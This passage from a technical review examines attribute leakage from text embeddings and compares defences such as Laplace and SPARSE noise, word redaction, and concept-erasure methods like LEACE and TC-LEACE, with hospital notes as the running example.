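Untargeted noise provides most of the protection. Targeting the noise lowers the leakage rate further, but usually by less than ten percentage points. The one large gain is for sex in MIMIC-III, where guessing alone could be right more than 28% of the time.

The 29% leakage rate for age after SPARSE is more worrying, because exact ages are hard to guess. If 70 ages are equally likely, the attack still reveals about 0.9 bits of information about age, down from 2.6 bits without noise. That is more than the 0.5 bits it revealed about sex without noise.

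To measure the cost, Tsai and colleagues used STS12, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Utility is the correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the vectors, multiplied by 100:

| Privacy budget | Leakage, Laplace | Leakage, SPARSE | Utility, Laplace | Utility, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5 | 7% | 4% | 29 | 34 |
| ε = 10 | 22% | 19% | 61 | 65 |
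| ε = 20 | 38% | 37% | 72 | 73 |
| ε = 40 | 48% | 48% | 74 | 74 |
| No noise | 60% | 60% | 74 | 74 |

At ε = 10, SPARSE lowers leakage from 60% to 19% and utility from 74 to 65. At ε = 20, utility falls by only about one point, but the attacker still recovers 37% of the sensitive words. SPARSE has almost no advantage over the Laplace mechanism at that setting.

The trade-off between leakage and utility differs between collections. On questions from the website Quora, SPARSE at ε = 10 cut leakage from 89% to 34% and utility only from 84 to 82, while Laplace noise left leakage at 57% and utility at 70. On STS14, a collection of sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked more than Laplace noise at every ε tested from 20 upwards, for example 15% against 11% at ε = 30. This contradicts Tsai and colleagues' statement that SPARSE does better at all noise levels. They didn't measure utility on MIMIC-III or PII-Masking-300K,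 so these results don't show how well a search of hospital notes would work once noise had lowered the leakage.

### Testing the guarantee

SPARSE satisfies metric local differential privacy, but with an unusual definition of distance. It divides the squared difference in each number by that number's noise scale before adding up:

distance = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (mᵢ + δ))

Here mᵢ is the rescaled mask value, and δ = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. Suppose two vectors differ by 0.1 in a single number whose mask value is 0. Their ordinary distance is 0.1, so at ε = 10 the Laplace mechanism limits the factor to e¹, or about 2.7. SPARSE's distance is 0.1 / √0.000001 = 100, so its limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is no limit in practice.

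Tsai and colleagues prove that the two guarantees are equivalent "up to constant factors", but the constant depends on the smallest noise scale. With a scale of 0.000001, the exponent can be 1,000 times larger than under the Laplace mechanism. SPARSE is designed to leave some numbers almost unchanged, and its formal guarantee offers little reassurance if those numbers also reveal the attribute.

The amount of noise is a separate problem, and it affects the Laplace results too. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise of length 0.28 to a GTR-base vector lowers its cosine similarity to the original to 0.918. This implies that the vectors are only about 0.6 long, so noise of length 77 would be more than 100 times as long as the vectors.

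STS12 compares two noisy vectors at a time. If both carried that much noise, the random part of the sum used to compute cosine similarity would typically be over 200, while the part due to the sentences would be less than 1. Utility would then be close to 0, consistent with the near-chance accuracy in Du and colleagues' 768-number test. But Tsai and colleagues report utility of 61 for Laplace noise and 65 for SPARSE. These scores also have a standard deviation of 0.00 over five runs, which is surprising for a random method.

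The most likely explanation is that the experiments used much shorter noise than the formula gives, or much longer vectors than Wang and colleagues' figures imply. If the Laplace noise had a length of about 1, for instance, the true ε would be 768, and the permitted factor for vectors 1 apart would have 334 digits. The measured leakage rates would still describe the noise Tsai and colleagues added, but they wouldn't be evidence of what ε = 10 achieves. If a hospital followed the formula exactly, its search tool might return random notes.

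### Attackers who allow for the noise

Even though Tsai and colleagues retrained their attacks for each defence, the choice of attack matters a great deal. On STS12 at ε = 10, SPARSE had these effects:

| Attack | No noise | SPARSE | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60% | 19% | 68% |
| Simple word classifier | 53% | 30% | 44% |
| GEIA | 25% | 16% | 38% |

As with the heavier noise described earlier, the simple classifier recovers more than Vec2Text from the noisy vectors. Vec2Text was the study's default attack, and Tsai and colleagues report no rates by category for the classifier. Ages and diseases may therefore be more exposed than the rates reported for the protected vectors suggest.

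An attack designed for noise, like that of Wang and colleagues, can do better still. Its denoiser is a neural network h that estimates the original vector from a noisy one, y. Training it would normally require clean vectors, which the attacker doesn't have. But if the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, the attacker can estimate the denoiser's squared error from noisy vectors alone:

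estimated error = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² × Σᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂yᵢ − nσ²

The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the vector. The sum in the second measures how strongly each output number responds to the matching input number. A denoiser that copied its input would score 0 on the first term and 2nσ² on the second. Subtracting the constant nσ² leaves a total of nσ², the average squared length of the noise. To score lower, a denoiser has to respond less to random variation without moving the vectors too far.

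The attacker doesn't need to know σ in advance. They can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

This denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error from GTR-base vectors, but that improved the attack considerably. On medical exam questions, the reconstructions had a token F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.53 for a retrained Vec2Text and 0.85 on clean vectors. Doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02, which is more noise than the attacker had trained for, lowered token F1 on the main test texts only from 0.77 to 0.72.

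Wang and colleagues tested Gaussian noise, not Laplace noise or SPARSE. In a 768-number embedding, Laplace noise is very similar to Gaussian noise because both have a random direction and a nearly constant length, so a similar attack would probably work against it. SPARSE's uneven noise might even help an attacker who can query the system, because they could embed one text repeatedly to see which numbers vary least, then rely on those.

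Some evidence suggests that denoising works against Laplace noise on token vectors. *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the noise and the words together, using a language model to identify plausible word sequences. It always outperformed an attack that picks the word with the nearest vector, for both Laplace and Gaussian noise.

A defender also has to avoid releasing the same vector repeatedly with fresh noise. Du and colleagues point out that privacy budgets add up, so ten noisy copies at ε = 10 have a total budget of 100. An attacker with 25 copies could average them and reduce the length of the noise vector to about a fifth. A hospital that re-embeds its notes every night should therefore reuse the first noisy vector of each unchanged note.

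### Do a few numbers hold the attribute?

SPARSE works best if the sensitive information sits in a small part of the vector. As evidence that it does, Tsai and colleagues compared the 10% of the vector's numbers that changed most when they removed sensitive words with the 10% that changed least, and found a highly significant difference. But they chose the groups by how much the numbers changed, so they were almost certain to find a difference.

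Better evidence comes from masks trained to protect particular gendered words, which reduced leakage of those words by 61%, of similar words by 41% and of unrelated words by 18%. The masks therefore do direct the noise towards related information. This still doesn't show that the numbers that receive little noise are free of that information, since another attack might make better use of them.

A study of chest X-rays suggests that demographic information may be spread across much of an embedding. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict patients' sex, age, ethnicity and type of insurance from image embeddings of 512 or 1,376 numbers. They ranked the numbers by their influence on the predictions, removed the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and trained new networks on the rest. Removing half the numbers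 lowered the AUROC for sex by less than 0.01 and hardly changed the other predictions.

The networks could evidently switch to other numbers that carried the same information. Text embeddings could behave differently, because a patient's sex affects much of a chest X-ray, while a single word such as "male" may affect a sentence's vector in fewer ways. Long clinical notes are probably more like the X-rays, because they contain many separate clues to the patient's sex. Researchers could check this by training a new probe on only the numbers to which SPARSE adds the least noise.

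SPARSE may also miss unstated attributes because its training pairs differ only in the listed words. If the owner lists "male" and "he" but not "prostate", a mention of an enlarged prostate appears in both versions of a note, so the mask can't learn from it. Tsai and colleagues measured leakage only for stated details, so their rates don't show whether a probe could still infer the patient's sex. Laplace noise doesn't depend on such a list, but it reduces utility more for the same protection on most of the collections they tested.

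### Removing the words before embedding

A simpler defence is to delete sensitive words before the model sees the text. Tsai and colleagues tried this with Microsoft's Azure Language Service, which replaces personal details with asterisks. They also tried replacing each sensitive word with a random word or with another of the same kind, such as one city for another. They didn't measure leakage for these methods and assumed that it was zero:

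| Method | STS12 leakage | STS12 utility | FIQA leakage | FIQA utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | 74 | 77% | 34 |
| Deletion | 0% (assumed) | 59 | 0% (assumed) | 21 |
| Random replacement | 0% (assumed) | 61 | 0% (assumed) | 19 |
| Replacement of the same kind | 0% (assumed) | 64 | 0% (assumed) | 18 |
| SPARSE, ε = 20 | 37% | 73 | 53% | 33 |
| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19% | 65 | 32% | 23 |

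FIQA is a collection of financial questions, and its utility score measures how well a search ranks the relevant passages.

Tsai and colleagues divide the fall in leakage by the fall in utility and conclude that SPARSE offers the better trade-off. On STS12, SPARSE scores 23 and the other methods score between 4 and 6. But they used SPARSE at ε = 20, where more than half of the leakage remains. This measure gives high scores to defences that do very little. At ε = 40, SPARSE scores about 125, even though the attacker still recovers 48% of the sensitive words. At ε = 10, it scores 4.5, about the same as deletion.

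At similar utility, replacing sensitive words looks at least as good as adding noise. On STS12, replacing them with words of the same kind gives a utility of 64 and an assumed leakage of zero, while SPARSE at ε = 10 gives a utility of 65 and a leakage of 19%. Assuming zero leakage favours replacement, because software misses some sensitive words and an attacker can guess others from context.

In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to infer people's sex from 1,249 short medical cases after ordinary de-identification, which removes names and other direct identifiers. The model's AUROC was 0.89. After four editing programs removed or neutralised words that indicate sex, such as "he" and "wife", the model could still infer sex from context, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74. The same model had supplied the labels, so these scores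 may be somewhat high.

Duong and colleagues tested the text rather than its embedding, but a good probe might find some of the same clues in an embedding of the edited text.

The audit also suggests that careful deletion can leave text almost as useful as before. One of the programs changed only 1.3% of the characters, and a language model answered exam questions about the cases with 73.0% accuracy both before and after. Azure's deletion did more damage in Tsai and colleagues' tests, perhaps because names and places often determine whether two sentences match or a passage answers a question. A hospital could remove words that state a patient's sex from its notes and keep the disease names its search tool needs.

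Another option is to add Laplace noise to each word's vector and replace the word with the one nearest the result. Asghar and colleagues found that this nearly always returns either the original word or an unrelated one. In their example, a patient diagnosed with depression became one "diagnosed with evanston", while the first name, Maria, stayed the same. Words have few close neighbours in a space with so many dimensions, so the method rarely finds a near-synonym that would hide the original and preserve the meaning.

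Replacing words by a fixed rule has a different weakness: an attacker who learns the rule can reverse it. Duong and colleagues built a program that swapped every word for a person's sex with its opposite, which misled the language model about the sex of 74% of the people. By several common measures, this was the most private method they tested. When they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. Random replacements avoid this problem because an attacker can't reverse them just by knowing the method.

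## Can an attribute be erased from vectors that remain useful?

Noise disturbs everything in a vector, including the information used for search. Erasure is meant to remove only the information about one attribute, such as sex. Hiding a binary attribute from linear probes is easy and often causes little loss of accuracy. Neural networks can usually still recover the attribute, and the methods that prevent this have been tested on only a few narrow tasks.

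### Training against an adversary

One approach is to train the embedding model itself to hide the attribute. SurfaceLoRA, the defence that Liu and colleagues tried on hospital notes, does this with a discriminator. An older version uses gradient reversal in a network with three parts: an encoder that turns a text into a vector, a classifier that uses the vector for a permitted task, and an adversary that uses it to predict the attribute.

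Training normally works backwards from an error, calculating a gradient that shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the vector to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. As in SurfaceLoRA, the adversary therefore learns to predict the attribute while the encoder learns to hide it. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute.

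Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. The vectors had to remain useful for predicting either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to be erased were race, sex and age (18–34 or 35 and over). Each attribute had two groups of equal size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The race labels came from a program that used the writer's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect.

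During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to within four percentage points of 50% in every test, which suggested that the attribute had gone. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary:

| Permitted task | Attribute | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
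| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the probe's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment test, but only 16% for sex. The encoder had learnt to hide the attribute from the one adversary it was trained against, and a new probe could use traces which that adversary had not detected. Some of these traces were probably rare words, since the tweets that new probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the others.

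Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and groups of up to five adversaries sometimes reduced the leakage. The best settings differed between attributes. They brought the new probe's accuracy to within three to five points of 50%, but none removed the leakage completely.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned how much of this leakage was real. They repeated the experiments on sex and age, but tested the probes on tweets by people who weren't in the training data. After adversarial training, the probes' accuracy was 53.7% for sex and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, nearly all of the same probes' scores were between 48% and 53%.

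Probes trained on the undefended network also mostly failed on the other collections, so the failures show that the probes had learnt patterns specific to one collection, not that adversarial training works. An attacker with labels for some people in a stolen database could still use such patterns on the rest of the people in it, though the advantage here would be under four points. Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, which had leaked the most.

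### Removing one direction at a time

A hospital that buys its embeddings from an outside company can't retrain the model, but it can edit the vectors afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe to predict the attribute, and then remove from every vector the part that lies along the probe's weights w:

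x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

If w is (3, 4) and x is (2, 1), then w · x is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the new vector is (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Its score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Every other edited vector also scores 0, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. Another linear probe might still work by using a different direction, so the procedure trains a new one on the edited vectors, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe predicts the attribute better than guessing.

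Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to word vectors to hide whether a word was associated with men or women. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the association, then removes the direction it uses from the vectors. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting the association fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round of INLP also discards a dimension that may have held other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed words' nearest neighbours less, which matters for search.

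### LEACE and equal means

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every attribute group has the same mean vector.

The proof uses the fact that the average linear score of a group equals the score of the group's average vector. If men and women have the same mean vector, every linear score therefore has the same average for both. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so replacing each score in a group with the group's average can never increase the loss. When both groups have the same average, a probe that ignores the vector and gives everyone that score does at least as well as the original probe.

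The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Reading from the right, the formula does the following:

1. It subtracts μ, the average of all the vectors.
2. W rescales the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated.
3. P keeps only the part that lies along the differences between the group means.
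4. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts what is left from the original vector.

LEACE removes one dimension to erase an attribute with two values, and at most k − 1 to erase one with k values. In a test that erased part-of-speech information from BERT's hidden states, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP hadn't finished after removing 360.

Equal means don't stop a nonlinear probe. Suppose four patients have these two-dimensional vectors:

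| | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman B | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Man A | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Man B | (0, −3) | (1, −3) |

Before erasure, the women's mean is (2, 0) and the men's is (0, 0), so the first number alone reveals a patient's sex. The two numbers are uncorrelated here, so LEACE sets the first to its overall average of 1. Both means are now (1, 0), and logistic regression gives every patient a probability of 0.5. But a probe that squares the second number gets 1 for both women and 9 for both men, so it separates the sexes perfectly.

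Even a linear rule can get three of the four patients right, by labelling anyone whose second number exceeds 2 a "man". The theorem covers probes that minimise a convex loss, not every cut-off someone might choose by hand.

### Tests on text vectors

The standard test uses nearly 400,000 short online biographies, labelled with the person's sex and one of 28 professions. Third-person biographies normally contain "he" or "she", so sex is mostly a stated attribute here. After LEACE was used to remove sex from BERT vectors, logistic regression could predict sex no better than by guessing. Its accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

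*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) found, however, that a neural network could still predict sex with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE. The paper's alternative, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just the mean, the same for both groups. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information in the vectors.

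Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a method called Obliviator. It trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the vector and the attribute are statistically independent. They tested the resulting vectors with several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the most accurate one. On BERT vectors of biographies and tweets, that probe was still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common group after the best earlier method, but close to that baseline after Obliviator.

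Obliviator hid race in tweets (again measured by dialect) with very little loss of accuracy on sentiment or mentions when it was given labels for those tasks, but the loss was larger without them. It also hid sex in biographies, and accuracy on the permitted task fell less when the vectors came from newer models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

These results show that an attribute can be hidden from neural networks for some tasks. They don't show that the vectors would still work for search, where a user may ask about anything, so no single set of task labels covers all the information that must be preserved. They also don't rule out untested attacks. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can both preserve a vector's other information and defeat every nonlinear attacker.

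### What erasure does to search

The best evidence on search comes from erasing a text's language rather than a personal attribute. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) used German and French versions of Swiss legal texts. Before erasure, a search with one version found the other among the top ten results 32.4% of the time, largely because texts in the same language lay close together. After LEACE, the rate rose to 96.4%. A linear probe's AUROC for language fell from 0.999 to 0.600, but a neural network still reached 0.961.

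LEACE therefore greatly improved search without hiding the attribute, so a hospital can't take better search results as evidence that its vectors leak less.

The improvement probably wouldn't carry over to sex or diagnosis. Language was irrelevant to meaning in this test, because the two versions of a text meant the same thing. In hospital notes, sex is correlated with pregnancy, prostate disease and many other things a doctor might search for. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), which applied LEACE to legal summaries from different publishers, also found the largest gains where the documents differed clearly in style or field.

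No published study appears to have erased a patient's sex, age or diagnosis from text embeddings and measured the effect on search. No recent test on text seems to have targeted age or diagnosis for erasure either. A study of erasure should also check the attributes it doesn't target, because erasing sex with LEACE removes a single dimension and could leave a patient's age and illnesses almost as easy to infer as before.

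### When the permitted task is linked to the attribute

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that an attribute could be hidden across a whole dataset but visible within part of it. For instance, a linear probe might fail to predict sex from biographies in general but succeed on nurses' biographies. He and colleagues proved that this is often unavoidable.

The theorem shows that two kinds of erasure can't both hold when a sensitive attribute is statistically associated with a permitted task and the vectors still carry a linear signal for that task. Global erasure gives the attribute groups the same mean vector across the whole population. Task-conditional erasure gives them the same mean vector among people with the same task label.

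In the earlier example, a researcher may know who has lung disease but not who smokes, and 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the disease. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with lung disease and 0 for the others, whether or not they smoke. The score then reveals nothing about smoking to someone who knows the diagnosis. But its average is 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers, and global erasure doesn't allow that gap. It could close the gap by raising non-smokers' scores by 0.4 relative to smokers':

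| Average score after global erasure | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung disease | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Without lung disease | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The overall average scores of smokers and non-smokers now match, but someone who knows a patient's diagnosis can use the score to guess whether they smoke. The score is also less useful for its permitted purpose, detecting lung disease. The gap between a smoker with lung disease and a non-smoker without it has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, and most comparisons between a sick patient in one group and a healthy patient in the other involve a sick smoker and a healthy non-smoker.

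In general, let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores of people with and without the permitted label, and let β, as before, be the difference in that label's rate between the attribute groups. If the score reveals nothing more within each label, the gap between the attribute groups is:

gap = β × (g₁ − g₀)

Global erasure requires a gap of zero. When β isn't zero, this forces g₁ = g₀, so the score no longer predicts the task on average. He et al. prove a matching result for perfect erasure, which leaves the vectors statistically independent of the attribute. A stronger global eraser therefore doesn't remove the conflict, even if it prevents every neural network from recovering the attribute.

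### An eraser for each task group

TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, calculates the difference between smokers' and non-smokers' mean vectors separately for patients with and without lung disease. It then removes the directions of both differences, using the same rescaling as LEACE. The hospital needs to know the smoking status and diagnosis of the patients it uses to build the eraser, but it can then apply one fixed formula to every vector without knowing the patient's diagnosis.

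TC-LEACE is designed to keep the part of the association that comes from the diagnosis itself. If the researcher is allowed to know who has lung disease, hiding what the disease implies about smoking adds no privacy.

The mathematics applies to any vectors, but He and colleagues tested it only on images. Their more realistic test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β was 0.77.

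The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
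| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176, and TC-LEACE reduced that loss by 76%. Leakage within each diagnosis was about the same for both. TC-LEACE looks worse in the top row only because it keeps the information about tubes that the diagnosis already implies, so an auditor who looked at that row alone would choose the wrong eraser.

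Neither method gave strong protection, since the best attack still had a conditional AUROC of about 0.77. TC-LEACE's benefit also depends on the type of model that uses the vectors. A neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, so a hospital whose partners use neural networks would gain little by switching to TC-LEACE.

The estimates for tubes without a collapsed lung are rough, because each test set had only 34 such images. Some of the leakage measured with logistic regression came from applying the erasers to new patients. When He and colleagues instead fitted each eraser to the same vectors they released, logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This result supports the theorem more directly, because LEACE's global guarantee held for those vectors but some leakage remained within the groups.

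The same paper also tested an existing defence for medical images, which subtracts the part of each vector that can be predicted from the sensitive attribute. This raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. Correcting for the overall difference between groups can therefore make the attribute easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

The second test used four embedding models on celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage, measured as the best attack's advantage over guessing. TC-LEACE left very slightly less.

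Most of these pairs were only weakly associated, so LEACE did little damage to the permitted task and TC-LEACE had little to repair. TC-LEACE's advantage across all 85 pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two-thirds of the linear loss that came from comparing people in different attribute groups. He and colleagues could predict this loss from the original vectors with an average error of about 0.003, so a hospital could estimate it before erasing anything.

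### Erasure or noise?

Erasure and noise offer different kinds of guarantee. Erasure makes groups alike on average, while noise limits how confidently anyone can link a single vector to one text over another:

| Method | Formal guarantee | Attacker it covers | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | None | None | Attribute and task labels, and access to the model |
| LEACE | Equal group means in the data used to build it | Linear probes | Attribute labels |
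| TC-LEACE | Equal group means for each task label in that data | Linear probes, even if they know the task label | Attribute and task labels for the same people |
| Obliviator | None on new data | None formally, though it held against the nonlinear probes tested | Attribute labels, and preferably task labels |
| Laplace noise | A limit on how far the odds between two texts can shift | Any attacker | No labels |
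| SPARSE | A similar limit, but much weaker where it adds little noise | Any attacker | A list of sensitive words |

Noise has the broader guarantee, since it covers every attacker and every attribute, including ones nobody thought to list, but that guarantee is often weak at the privacy budgets researchers use for embeddings. LEACE's guarantee is exact but narrow, and it can do little to hinder an attacker with a neural network, as the 98.6% accuracy on biographies shows. With either method, the hospital has to rely on leakage measured under strong attacks.

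Erasure needs labels, which can be hard to get. A hospital usually records sex and age, but a website that wants to hide its users' sex may have to ask for it first. Kiepura and colleagues tried replacing the labels with clusters found automatically in the vectors. On legal texts in three languages, this worked as well as ordinary LEACE because the clusters followed the languages. On court summaries from three publishers, a linear classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.615 when they used the real labels. The method would probably work less well for sex, which is unlikely to produce such distinct clusters.

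The number of labels matters too, because LEACE's guarantee only covers the data used to build it. He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the AUROC that a linear probe could reach on new vectors:

AUROC ≈ Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n × p(1 − p))))

Here d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of labelled vectors, p is the share of them with the attribute, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and equal groups, the estimate is 0.65 for 10,000 labelled notes and 0.52 for a million. A real probe would do somewhat worse, because it must learn the remaining difference from limited data. For a rare diagnosis, p(1 − p) is small, so the hospital would need many more notes for the same protection.

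Erasure also requires choosing each attribute in advance. Hiding sex, five racial groups and ten age bands from linear probes would remove at most 14 of the 768 dimensions (1 + 4 + 9), but a patient's town or HIV status could remain in the rest. None of these studies tested whether inversion could reconstruct texts from erased vectors. An attacker who recovered the words "72-year-old male" would learn the patient's age and sex without a probe.
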